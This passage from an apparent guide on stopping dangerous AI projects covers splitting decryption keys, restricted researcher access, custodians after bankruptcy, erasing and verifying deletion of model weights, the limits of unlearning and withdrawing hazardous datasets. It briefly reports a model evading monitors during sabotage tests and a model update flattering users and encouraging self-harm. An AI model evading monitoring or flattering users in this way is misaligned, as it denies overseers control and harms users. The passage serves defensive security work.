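| 4 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |

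A three-of-five scheme protects equally well against loss and theft. If theft would be much worse than losing the model, a four-of-five scheme may be better. Three of five makes more sense when the weights are evidence in a court case and the company must not lose them.

The 0.12% figure is too low because the holders' losses won't be independent. They might all keep their shares on the same faulty device, work in a building that burns down, or leave in the same round of layoffs. Even a 1% chance of an event that destroys all five shares would raise the total risk to about 1.1%, almost ten times as high. The holders should therefore work for different organisations, live in different places and store their shares in different ways.

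The calculation also covers only one period. If 5% is the risk per year and nobody replaces missing shares, each holder has a 23% chance of losing theirs within five years, and the chance of losing the archive rises to 8%. If the holders check their shares every year and replace any that are missing, the five-year risk of losing the archive is about 0.6%. The annual test of the archive is a good time to do this.

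When the holders combine their shares, the whole key temporarily exists on one computer. That computer should have no network connection, and staff should wipe it afterwards. At level 5, RAND also rules out any backup method of recovering a lost key. Splitting the key means the company can lose a few shares and still recover it without creating a back door, but the company must accept that losing too many destroys the model. It can also destroy the model deliberately by destroying enough shares.

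### Letting researchers use the model

A stored model poses its original dangers again whenever a researcher runs it. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people at both companies were debating whether to keep their future top models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson responded, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company is also responsible for how it uses its models itself.

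OpenAI had to secure Astra during development while its staff kept working with the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened access to them. It also monitored every use of Astra with tools and kept staff on call to stop anything suspicious. Before the model became widely available inside the company as a coding agent, it had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use.

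OpenAI also designed its network so that breaking into one part would not by itself give access to the internet or the company's other internal networks. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. That is a large expense for a company running thousands of agents, but a trivial one for a few researchers studying a stopped model.

Monitoring is not enough by itself, however. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes did so during sabotage tasks. A developer that has stopped work on a model because it is dangerous should therefore run it only where it can't do much harm even if nobody notices what it is doing.

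**Who may apply.** Incident investigators, safety researchers and people who defend the kinds of systems the model could attack have good reasons to use it, whether or not they work for the company, but product teams don't. RAND's level 3 would let up to 50 people work directly with the weights on an isolated network, though some of its experts thought the total with access should be in the low tens. A stopped model needs no more than a handful of users at a time.

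Access rules can be much looser for harmless models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that developers can request access to that retired model and the company intends to grant it "liberally".

Researchers who apply to use the stored model should have to name a question that they can't answer with the existing logs or a weaker model, and a date when the work will end. The panel that decided to keep the weights can approve the project, but it should not allow anyone to make the model more capable. Researchers should delete any modified versions when they finish.

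Researchers should work with the model where it is stored instead of receiving a copy. It should run in a locked room on machines with no outside connection, and no one should work there alone or bring in a phone. If an experiment needs the internet, researchers can simulate it inside the room.

RAND suggests, among other methods, limiting outgoing data to 400 kilobytes an hour. A two-terabyte model might be compressed to 500 gigabytes and still work fairly well. At 400 kilobytes an hour, a thief would need more than 140 years to copy out the compressed version.

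A 400-kilobyte limit on outgoing data protects the weights but not the model's outputs, because 400 kilobytes is enough for about 65,000 words of plain text, which could include several working cyberattacks. A reviewer from outside the research team therefore has to read everything before it leaves. Scores and written conclusions can normally go out, but attack code should stay inside unless the people who can fix the flaw it exploits need it.

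The limit must also suit the model's size. At level 5, RAND would allow up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network, which is enough to remove the same compressed model in ten months. RAND also wants several people to approve each transfer, so a thief would have trouble using the whole allowance. But researchers mostly need to take out text and tables, so there is no reason to allow so much.

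### If the company fails, is sold or changes its policy

All these rules depend on the company continuing to exist and enforce them. Anthropic's firm promise to preserve its released models lasts only as long as the company does, and the company hasn't said who would look after them afterwards.

A company's policy on stored models can change. Anthropic says in *Model deprecations* that it hopes to make its past models publicly available again at some point. That would be welcome for most of them, but the company should keep hazardous models separate from any archive built for eventual release, under rules that forbid releasing them.

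New owners can also put pressure on a company, so RAND recommends vetting investors at level 4. Anthropic has since gone public, and a listed company can't choose who buys its shares, although it can still limit what shareholders can demand.

Bankruptcy can end the old management's control. A court can approve the sale of almost anything the company owns, including model weights and records of users' private conversations, to pay its creditors.

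US bankruptcy law gives personal data some protection. If selling it would break the company's privacy policy, the court generally has to appoint an ombudsman and hold a hearing first. The law has no equivalent for dangerous model weights that contain no personal data. A stopped model also has no users to complain, so the court might not learn that the weights listed among the company's assets are dangerous.

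A company at risk of bankruptcy should delete the model's weights or hand them to someone else while it can still pay its debts. Once it has filed for bankruptcy, it generally needs the court's permission to dispose of valuable property outside its normal business, and creditors may object if someone would pay for the model.

Several kinds of institution could take over a model, but all of them have drawbacks.

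| Custodian | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Another AI developer | Has the staff and hardware to secure and study the model | Could profit from using it |
| A commercial escrow company (a firm that holds software or documents for others) | Has no use for the model | Probably can't stop government hackers; could itself go bankrupt |
| A government agency or national laboratory | Has guards and secret networks, and is unlikely to go bankrupt | Might use the model for spying or cyberattacks, with little public oversight |
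| A university or non-profit institute | Has a research purpose and little commercial interest | Often has weak security and uncertain funding |

A government is the custodian best able to protect a model that is good at hacking, but also the one most likely to want to use it. It is probably best not to give any single institution everything needed to use the model. For example, a government laboratory could store the encrypted tapes while the company holds two of the five key shares and three independent organisations hold one each. Neither the laboratory nor a buyer of the company could then use the model alone, because the laboratory would have no key shares and the buyer would get two shares but no tapes.

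This arrangement needs a contract that specifies when the holders may combine their shares and who replaces a holder that closes down. The contract should also require holders to obey court orders, or the arrangement could look like a scheme to hide evidence. The main drawback is that investigators might wait weeks for several organisations to agree.

Someone also has to check that the custodian follows the rules. A separate RAND report outlines several ways to check AI developers' security, including government-enforced standards, a federal programme that approves developers for government work, and an industry group that certifies its members. Of these, only government-enforced standards seem suitable for a long-term archive. A custodian that sells nothing has little to lose if the government won't buy from it, and it could leave an industry group.

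Even a perfectly secure archive won't stop a buyer from rebuilding the model. The buyer may acquire the code and hire the staff, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some technical ideas can spread through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The sale contract can forbid the buyer to restart the project, but someone has to be able to enforce that ban after the original company is gone.

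## Destroying a model and showing that it is gone

A developer can destroy every copy of a model that it knows about and show an outside inspector that a particular machine no longer holds the weights, but it can't prove that no other copy exists. The search for copies therefore matters more than the method of erasing them.

### The order of the work

1. Get written authority that names the models and derivatives it covers, with a lawyer's confirmation that no legal hold remains.
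2. Turn off automatic backups and replication for the affected storage. Otherwise a scheduled job may copy the model again, or restore it after staff have deleted it.
3. Finish the list of copies that staff began in the first days, and search for copies that nobody has reported.
4. Trace the derivatives and decide what to do with each one.
5. Move the logs, test results and anything else the company is keeping to separate storage, and check that the files open.
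6. Erase the working copies, then the backups, then the archive.
7. Check each erasure.
8. Sign a record of the deletion, and set a date to confirm that any remaining backups have expired.

Staff destroy the archived copy last because they may need it to identify a suspicious file, and its fingerprint will match only exact copies. They could also keep a random sample of the weights, perhaps a million out of a trillion. That is too few to run the model, but a lightly retrained stolen copy would still have almost the same numbers in the same places. A match would be strong evidence that a file came from the model, but a thief could rearrange the weights to avoid one, so a mismatch would be only weak evidence that it didn't.

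### Counting the copies

Suppose every legal hold on Kestrel, the hypothetical model that could attack hospital networks, has ended, and the company has decided to destroy it. Kestrel's one trillion parameters (individual weights) take up 2 TB at two bytes each.

A checkpoint that allows training to resume is much larger. In one common setup, it holds four numbers for every parameter:

- the working value, at 2 bytes
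- a more precise version of that value, at 4 bytes, because many training adjustments are too small to register in the 2-byte version
- a running average of the recent signals telling the parameter which way to move, at 4 bytes
- a running average of the squares of those signals, at 4 bytes, which helps to set the size of the next adjustment

That makes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB per checkpoint, so fifty checkpoints take up 700 TB. The other quantities in this inventory are invented too, but a search might find similar ones.

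| What the company finds | Calculation | Size | Usable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints in the main storage | 50 × 14 TB | 700 TB | 50 |
| Automatic replicas in a second data centre | 50 × 14 TB | 700 TB | 50 |
| Weights left on test servers | 20 × 2 TB | 40 TB | 20 |
| Versions with further training | 8 × 2 TB | 16 TB | 8 |
| Encrypted archive tapes | 2 × 2 TB | 4 TB | 2 |
| Compressed versions | 6 × 0.5 TB | 3 TB | 6 |
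| A smaller model trained to imitate Kestrel | 1 × 0.2 TB | 0.2 TB | 1 |
| **Total** | | **1,463.2 TB** | **137** |

The checkpoints take up almost 96% of the space, but 37 of the 137 models are in the other 4%. A company that erased 99% of the data could still have a dozen working models left, so it should measure its progress by the number of copies rather than by terabytes.

Searching for very large files will miss many checkpoints. When thousands of chips train a model together, each usually saves its own part. If 2,000 chips share a 14 TB checkpoint, each part is only 7 GB. Staff should check the total size of folders and search for the file formats that the training software uses.

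The search for copies should also cover places people rarely think of as model storage, such as the local disks of machines that ran tests, files that a system saved automatically when it crashed, and accounts belonging to former employees or outside testers. Failed drives are particularly easy to forget. A drive that breaks during training may go back to its manufacturer under warranty with part of a checkpoint still on it.

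### Deciding which derivatives to destroy

The compressed and retrained versions of Kestrel, and the smaller model trained to imitate it, should also be destroyed unless somebody can show that a particular one lacks the dangerous ability. People train imitations to reproduce the original's abilities, and this one takes up a tenth of the space, which makes it easier to steal.

The decision is harder when the company has used a few of Kestrel's outputs to train a product that thousands of customers now rely on. The product may have learned nothing dangerous from them, so destroying it without testing it first would be excessive, unless a court or regulator had ordered the company to delete everything derived from the model. The company should test the product before destroying Kestrel so that it can compare the two.

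Staff can find derivatives only if somebody recorded which model produced which data. Without such records, a company will have to rely on people's memories, and should say so in the deletion record.

### Clear, purge and destroy

NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2, 2025) is the usual American reference for erasing storage. It covers three methods, which Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) define in the July 2025 public draft. NIST published the final version that September.

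| Method | What staff do | Who could still recover the data | Use for a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrite everything that ordinary commands can reach, or reset the device | Possibly someone with specialist skills | A temporary measure |
| Purge | Use the drive's own erase commands, destroy its encryption key or, on some magnetic media, apply a strong magnetic field | Nobody, even with the best laboratory techniques | Servers and drives that the company wants to reuse |
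| Destroy | Burn, melt or disintegrate the device | Nobody, and nobody can reuse the device either | Archive tapes, broken drives and anything that staff can't purge |

Ordinary deletion often removes only the record of where a file is, and leaves the contents until something overwrites them. Clearing is better, but it can miss part of a modern drive. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage where the user can reach only 900 GB. The drive uses the rest to replace worn-out sections, and old data may remain there. The hidden 124 GB could hold a complete model with 60 billion parameters at two bytes each.

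Overwriting a drive repeatedly doesn't reach its hidden areas. People used to overwrite hard drives as many as 39 times, but the draft advises against this because the extra passes add very little protection. Purging works better because its commands reach the hidden areas, though the company has to trust that the manufacturer built those commands properly.

Physical destruction is also easy to do badly. A magnetic field strong enough to erase old tapes may be too weak for newer ones, and it is unlikely to erase a solid-state drive, which doesn't store data magnetically. Bending a drive or shooting a hole through it can leave readable sections. The draft advises against shredding or crushing for anything but the least sensitive data, because modern drives store so much in such a small area. Häggström's idea of putting gasoline in the sprinklers would stop a model from running, but staff would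 still have to search the wreckage for drives that hadn't burned completely.

For details on erasing each type of drive, NIST now refers readers to the IEEE 2883 standard, National Security Agency specifications, or another standard their organisation has approved.

### Destroying the key

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying every copy of its key. It is the fastest way to destroy a large model. Overwriting 700 TB at one gigabyte per second would take about eight days, while destroying a key takes a fraction of a second.

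Destroying the key leaves the encrypted data in place, so the method fails completely if a copy of the key survives. It also does nothing about unencrypted copies of the data. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn against relying on it if anyone stored sensitive data on a device before turning on encryption, or if nobody knows whether that happened. This is a serious problem for a company that encrypts a model only after discovering that it is dangerous, because the old unencrypted files may still be on the original disks even if staff have deleted them.

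Many systems use two layers of keys. An inner key encrypts the weights, and an outer key encrypts the inner key. Destroying the outer key is enough only if nobody has an unprotected copy of the inner one. A server needs the inner key whenever it decrypts the model, so staff have to check for copies on every machine that has run the model. Encryption software may also leave keys in ordinary files on the same disk.

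If the company has split the key that decrypts the model's weights so that any three of five holders can recover it, destroying three shares should be enough. Destroying all five is safer, because a holder may have forgotten making a copy. One forgotten share can't unlock the weights, so splitting the key makes both storage and deletion more reliable, provided that no one kept the complete key after combining the shares.

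Once the holders have destroyed their shares, staff should burn or melt the tapes too. Destroying two tapes costs little, and the company no longer has to worry that a forgotten key will turn up in ten years.

### Copies in the cloud

A company that rents storage can't melt the provider's drives, which probably also hold other customers' data. It may not even know which drives its files are on. Chandramouli and Hibbard note that cryptographic erasure may be the only practical way to purge cloud storage. Guidance is still limited. SNIA, a storage industry trade association, lists an IEEE guide to erasing data in cloud and virtual storage as under development.

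When a customer deletes a file, the provider may still have copies in other locations and older versions in its backups. The provider usually overwrites backups on a schedule, not on request. Suppose its contract allows it 90 days to finish. If the company deletes Kestrel on March 1, it can't describe the deletion as complete until May 30, when it should get written confirmation from the provider. It should also ask whether the provider's employees could restore a backup in the meantime.

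The company can avoid most of this delay if it encrypted the model before uploading it and kept the key elsewhere. Destroying the key then makes every replica and backup unreadable at once. If the provider manages the key, the company has to find out how long the provider takes to delete it and whether it keeps backups of the key. A developer should settle these points before it trains a model, because it can't encrypt backups that already exist.

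### Checking the result and signing a record

Chandramouli and Hibbard distinguish between verification, which means checking that the erasing process finished properly, and validation, which means deciding whether the data is gone. A solid-state drive put in a machine that erases magnetic disks can pass verification but fail validation, because the machine may work perfectly and still leave all the data intact.

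The draft doesn't require people to read back samples from a drive after erasing it, unless their organisation wants them to. For a dangerous model, this check is worth the extra hour. But sampling can't confirm a cryptographic erasure, because the encrypted data looks equally random before and after the key is destroyed. The company has to check what happened to the keys instead.

NIST's sample certificate records each drive's manufacturer, model and serial number, the method and tool staff used, how they checked the result, and who signed for it, where and when. Blancco, which sells erasure software, says the final version of NIST's guidance still calls for both kinds of check and a certificate for each device.

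A certificate for every drive is useful, but Chandramouli and Hibbard point out its main weakness. Unless the organisation has tracked its drives from the beginning, the certificates show only that it erased those particular drives, and not that it erased all the drives it should have. The record for a model therefore needs more:

- who authorised the deletion, and who confirmed that no legal hold applied
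- every copy on the list, with its location and fingerprint
- every system, supplier and person that staff checked, including those where they found nothing
- what the company did with each derivative
- which keys and shares it destroyed, and who watched
- any copies still awaiting erasure, with the expected date
- any copies that the company knows or suspects are out of its reach

Someone from outside the project should sign a statement of what was destroyed. A careful person can sign "We erased the 137 copies listed here and found no others", but not "Kestrel no longer exists", because there may be a copy that nobody found.

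### Proving that a machine is empty

An inspector who doesn't trust the company's record can test some of its machines directly. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a way to do this for small devices such as wireless sensors. The inspector sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory, then asks for the data back. Nobody can compress truly random data, so a device that had kept part of its old contents wouldn't have room for all the new data and couldn't return it all.

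Returning all the data is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a shorter version in which the device sends back only a checksum, a short string computed from all the data. The calculation needs a secret number that arrives at the end of the transmission. Otherwise, a compromised device could calculate the checksum as the data arrived without storing any of it. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds, and computing the fastest checksum took another 28 seconds.

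The inspector can also save time by checking random samples. In Perito and Tsudik's example, a device has 5,120 blocks of memory, 51 of which still contain something they shouldn't, and the inspector checks 512 blocks. Their formula gives a 99.4% chance of finding at least one of the 51 (the paper prints 99.94%, apparently by mistake). A compressed 500 GB copy of Kestrel would take up a thirtieth of a server with 15 TB of disks, so by the same formula, 200 random checks would have about a 99.9% chance of detecting it.

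samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, an undated post from Amodo Design, describes early attempts to do this on AI hardware. The server generates the data itself from a short starting number, which avoids sending hundreds of terabytes over a network. Each piece of data depends on earlier pieces, so a server that has thrown some away can't recalculate them before the inspector's time limit runs out.

The team ran a basic version on a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, and wiped more than 1,900 MB of its 2 GB of memory. They estimate from speed tests on larger hardware that clearing the working memory of one tray of a modern AI server would take about 43 minutes. Filling the tray's 15 TB of disks could take more than 24 hours, because the drive they tested slowed to a small fraction of its advertised speed. The disk estimate matters more for a deleted model, since the weights are most likely to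 be on the disks.

The server also has to fill all its storage at the same time, or it could move the model from one disk to another between tests. The team expects less than one gibibyte (about 1.07 GB) would have to stay unwiped, for the basic software that keeps the machine running. That is far too little space to hold Kestrel's 500 GB, but a 32-byte encryption key or the code for a cyberattack would easily fit, so a successful test wouldn't rule those out.

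All such tests depend on the device getting no outside help. If it can forward the inspector's questions to another machine that has stored the random data, it can keep the model and still answer correctly. Bursuc, Gil-Pons and colleagues, in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, reduce this problem by timing each answer, so that help from a distant machine would arrive too late, though help from a nearby one might still arrive in time. Light can travel through about 100 km of optical fibre and back in a millisecond, so the inspector has to set a limit much shorter than that or disconnect the cables.

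Bursuc and colleagues also note that these tests have a different purpose from ordinary erasure tools. The tests show that a device has filled its memory with new data, but they aren't designed to stop a laboratory from recovering traces of the old data, so a company that plans to sell the drives still has to purge them.

### The copy on an undeclared machine

None of these tests can find a copy on a machine that the inspector doesn't know about. Suppose two companies each let an inspector test every server on their lists. One has deleted its model, while the other has kept a copy on an unlisted drive in somebody's garage. Any test of the listed servers would give the same result for both companies.

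Researchers working on international AI agreements have the same problem on a larger scale. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes chips that could verify what a data centre had been used for. If the chips covered nearly all of the data centre's work, inspectors could conclude that nobody had run a significant forbidden project there, but they would learn nothing about other sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), which proposes recording the data that moves in and out of AI machines, also does not cover undeclared hardware.

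*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on verifying agreements between rival countries, does the same. A reader objected that the proposed system would fail if a government could build a secret data centre. The author agreed that this problem was very important but thought the solutions were "more politics-shaped than they are technology-shaped".

Checking that a model has been deleted is harder than detecting a secret data centre. Training a large model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors might notice, but a copy of the model can be stored on a pocket-sized drive. Tracking chips can help find a hidden copy only when someone runs it, and a compressed copy might need just one server.

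It is also not straightforward to check what a declared chip has been used for. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever controls a machine can reset or forge the usage counters on today's AI chips, so a company can't show that it never ran a model just by handing over its chips' usage figures. The paper develops timing tests instead, including one that can indicate whether data is in a chip's own memory or somewhere slower, but it describes the results as indicators of use, not proof.

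The best evidence that no outside copy exists is how the company protected the model before destroying it. Suppose Kestrel had always been kept on an isolated network that physically limited outgoing data to 400 kilobytes an hour. In two years, at most 7 GB could have left that way, far less than even a compressed copy of the model. An inspector would still have to consider whether somebody carried out a drive, but could rule out a full copy sent over the network. A company that added the limit only after stopping the project could not show this for the months before.

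### Why unlearning is no substitute

A company that doesn't want to lose an expensive model may suggest removing only the dangerous part. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge or the influence of particular training data. If it worked reliably, the company could keep everything else the model had learned.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it. They also conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make doing so expensive. The paper is about models that anyone can download, but the same applies to stolen weights.

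Testing whether information is gone from a model is difficult too. Most recent research on this concerns personal data rather than dangerous abilities, but the problem is similar. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) argues that the outputs of a model trained in the usual way can't show that data is gone. An edited model can pass every test of its answers while the information remains in its earlier layers. The paper offers a method with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee covers the whole model only for a simple type of network that scored below 50% on a standard image-recognition test. The paper doesn't test the method on language models.

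A company under inspection may also control what the inspector sees. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that the provider itself returns the predictions an auditor examines. The provider could therefore block certain questions so that the model appears to have forgotten the data, without changing its weights. The paper concludes that no existing way to verify unlearning is both accurate and widely usable.

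General damage can also look like selective forgetting, because a model that has become worse at everything may fail to recognise the deleted records. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) recommends that auditors separately check whether the model still recognises those records and whether it still performs well on everything else. The paper also warns that someone with copies of the model from before and after the change may be able to work out which records the company tried to remove.

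Other researchers have tried to verify the process instead of the model's answers. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes a method in which the developer logs each training step and the data it used, so an auditor can confirm that the deleted data played no part. The log can be good evidence about one training run, but the developer could have done another without logging it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that cryptographic proofs of unlearning don't establish that the company has replaced the old model with the new one.

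Even perfect unlearning would produce a new, safer model without removing the old one, so Kestrel's company would still have 137 dangerous copies to destroy. If it wants a safe successor, it would probably do better to train one without the dangerous material. Casper and colleagues report that this has worked well in some studies of biological knowledge, though one attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. This kind of filtering may also be hard to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

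### What deletion can't reach

Once a developer has released a model for download, deleting its own copy doesn't remove the copies other people have. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When an update to GPT-4o, which ran on OpenAI's own servers, turned out to flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can ask hosting sites to remove such a model, which will make it harder to find, but existing copies will keep working.

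The same is true of a stolen copy. The developer should still delete its own copies once investigators no longer need them, so that nobody else can steal them. But it should put more effort into warning the people the model could harm and fixing the flaws it could exploit.

Deletion also leaves what is needed to rebuild the model: the training data, the code and the team. If Kestrel's company still has these, destroying the weights protects people mainly by making a restart slow and expensive. That protection weakens as computing gets cheaper, and it is much weaker if the company has kept an early checkpoint, because most of the training is already done.

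## Training data, code and hazardous outputs

A developer should assess each item separately rather than delete everything that could help someone rebuild a dangerous model, because most of the code is harmless and some of the data and outputs can help protect people. It should destroy the items that would help an attacker a lot and defenders very little, and securely store those that would be useful to both.

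### Harmless alone, dangerous together

Model weights are dangerous almost by themselves, so a developer can make one decision that covers every copy. Training data and code are different, because an item that looks harmless can become dangerous when someone combines it with another item.

Suppose a skilled outsider would have to spend $60 million to build a model like the hypothetical Kestrel. With Kestrel's training code the cost would fall to $50 million, with its training data to $45 million, and with both to $15 million. (All these figures are invented.) Together the code and data save $45 million, because the outsider no longer has to work out which settings suit which data. Someone who assessed them separately would count only $25 million in savings, $10 million from the code and $15 million from the data.

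The company should therefore store the code and the data in different places, with different people in charge, so that a thief can't get both at once. It also has to reassess what it still holds whenever something leaks. If the code gets out, the value of the untouched data to the outsider rises from $15 million to $35 million.

### Three questions to ask about every item

1. **What would it add for a capable outsider?** Imagine someone with skills, money and bad intentions who has already read everything public on the subject. An item that would save this person two years matters far more than one that would save a week.
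2. **Can anyone rebuild it?** If the developer can, it loses little by destroying the item. If outsiders can too, destroying it doesn't protect anyone much.
3. **Do defenders need it?** Defenders include people who fix the flaws a model exploits, investigators, and researchers who build tools to detect dangerous models.

| Help to an outsider | Do defenders need it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Little | No | Follow the company's normal rules on keeping files |
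| Little | Yes | Keep it and share it |
| A lot | No | Destroy it once no legal hold applies |
| A lot | Yes | Keep it as securely as the weights, with an expiry date |

When it is unclear whether to destroy an item, the decision depends on whether the developer can rebuild it. The developer may as well destroy something it could rebuild in a week, but it should wait before destroying a unique record.

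Rebuilding a deleted model or dataset may not work. Tonkin and Tourte (2024), in *Challenges in Data Preservation for AI and ML Systems*, list reasons why researchers often can't reproduce a machine-learning experiment. Training involves randomness, software changes between versions, and the same experiment can give significantly different results on different cloud platforms. Some datasets also shrink over time. For example, researchers often share social media posts as a list of message IDs, and the messages disappear when users delete their accounts. A developer that is counting on a rebuild should try it once before destroying the original.

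Here is how the company might sort some of what Kestrel left behind.

| Item | Help to an outsider | Can the company rebuild it? | Do defenders need it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General training software | Little, because similar tools are public | Yes | No | Keep and reuse |
| Maps of real hospital networks | A lot | Slowly | Each hospital needs its own | Give each hospital its map, then destroy the collection |
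| Attack programs that Kestrel wrote | A lot, until hospitals install fixes | Not without the weights | Yes, to fix the flaws | Report the flaws; keep one copy offline until most hospitals have the fixes |
| Tests of hacking ability | Some, as practice material for another model | Slowly | Yes, to test later models | Keep in restricted storage |
| Program that rewarded Kestrel for successful attacks | A lot | Yes, in a few weeks | Rarely | Destroy |
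| Notes on methods that failed | Some, because they save wasted effort | No | Sometimes | Keep in restricted storage |

Notes on failed methods can be dangerous because a competitor can use them to skip approaches that don't work. They are easy to overlook because few people think of a failed experiment as dangerous.

The patients' forum posts in Kestrel's training data would give an attacker almost no extra help, but the company may still have to delete them for legal reasons.

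The project's own staff shouldn't answer the first question alone. After two years of work, they may think a trick is obvious even though an outsider would need months to discover it. Someone with similar skills who never worked on the project can judge this better.

### The 40,000 toxic molecules

The best-known case of hazardous outputs comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a US company that uses AI to look for new drugs. For a Swiss government laboratory's 2021 conference on security threats from new biology and chemistry, the company prepared a talk on how people could misuse its methods.

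The company's model, MegaSyn, normally proposed potential medicines, and its scoring penalised molecules that seemed likely to be toxic. Fabio Urbina and his colleagues reversed this penalty so that the model searched for toxic molecules instead. It produced deadly designs in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (Suuberg, 2022) gives the number of candidates as 40,000. Urbina told Scientific American, in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, that the experience was "a little surreal" because it was so similar to the company's ordinary work.

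The team didn't make any of the molecules, and it published an account of the experiment without listing them. In *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, Ekins and his co-authors call it a thought experiment that "evolved into a computational proof". They write that they could easily erase the molecules but couldn't delete the knowledge of how to create them again.

The altered model produced 40,000 molecules in six hours, or almost two every second, so anyone who has it could replace a deleted list in an afternoon. The alteration is also easy to repeat, because the idea behind it fits in one sentence. Deleting the list therefore protects people only from someone who has no similar model and doesn't know how to build one.

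The list of 40,000 molecules may not have been very dangerous. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) argues that the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons is unreasonable, partly because the world already has enough chemical weapons. Most of the molecules were also untested predictions, and an attacker would still have to make them, which is much harder than listing them.

On balance, the company should still delete the list. Even if nearly all the predictions are wrong, a few may be right, and the company can generate another list if a defender ever needs one.

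Kestrel's attack programs are harder to deal with because someone could use them the same day, and the company can't generate them again once it has destroyed the weights. It has to report the flaws they exploit before deleting them, because the programs are the best description of what needs fixing. Even after a software maker issues a fix, a program remains dangerous to every hospital that hasn't installed the fix.

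Outputs are also hard to find because staff paste them into emails, presentations and bug reports, and sometimes use them to train other models. A search of the project's output folder will miss most of these copies.

### Why withdrawn datasets keep circulating

If a hazardous dataset has never left the company, staff can list the copies and erase them as they would the weights. Once the company has shared it, withdrawing it mostly means asking other people to stop using it, and many won't.

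Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied three datasets used to develop face and person recognition in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). They started with a list of 54 and chose Labeled Faces in the Wild, the most influential, and the two most-cited datasets that their owners had withdrawn: MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of photographs of supposed celebrities, and DukeMTMC, which contained video of people on Duke University's campus. They then examined 946 papers that cited one of the three datasets, or something made from it, to see which had actually used the data.

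Microsoft and Duke's researchers took their datasets offline in April 2019. The next table shows what Peng and colleagues found afterwards.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the sample that used the data in 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Original dataset | Still on two public sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Public code repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |

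The sample covered about a fifth of the papers citing each dataset, so the full totals for 2020 were probably around 275 and 370. Even these estimates are likely to be too low, because the researchers kept finding derived datasets that weren't on their list and had no way to count use inside companies.

The study shows that withdrawal works badly because most researchers were using derived versions, which stayed online when the originals disappeared. It doesn't show that withdrawal had no effect, since nobody knows how many papers would have used the data otherwise. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) reports that someone uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to a file-sharing site less than two months after Microsoft removed it.

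The owners also never clearly told people to stop using the data. Microsoft told a newspaper that it had removed its dataset because "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised in the student newspaper for breaking the university's research rules, but the dataset's web page simply stopped working. Reviewers didn't catch the continued use either. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan had earlier counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its removal, many of them at the field's most prestigious conferences.

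Taking down the web pages removed a safeguard, because the licences disappeared with them. Microsoft had allowed only non-commercial research, but just 3 of the 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M included that restriction. A developer that withdraws a dataset should leave its licence and a notice online permanently.

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images handled their withdrawal much better. They had collected the dataset's thumbnails automatically from the internet. In 2020, two outside researchers showed that it contained many offensive images and used racist and misogynist slurs as labels. The creators took it offline, explained why in a public letter, and asked everyone to stop using it and delete their copies. They didn't try to clean it, because the images were too small for people to recognise all the offensive ones. Luccioni and colleagues found that researchers were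 still sharing and using the dataset after the withdrawal, and that two popular datasets made from it, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, remained in normal use.

Cleaning a dataset can work when its owner can identify the bad entries. The German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of almost 6 billion links to captioned images. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford University reported that they had confirmed about 1,000 links to images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took the list offline. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 suspect links with the help of child-protection organisations. Anyone with the old list could compare it with the new one and delete the links LAION had removed, but this didn't change models already trained on the old list.

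LAION could clean its list because child-protection organisations keep databases of known abuse images. Nobody keeps a similar database of text that could teach a model to attack a hospital, so a developer would have to find the dangerous entries itself and would probably miss some.

Publishing a cleaned version of a dataset also creates a new risk, because anyone who has the original can compare the two and find the dangerous entries the developer removed. Removing a lot of harmless material as well makes those entries harder to pick out. If they are very dangerous, the developer shouldn't reissue the dataset at all.

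### How to withdraw a dataset

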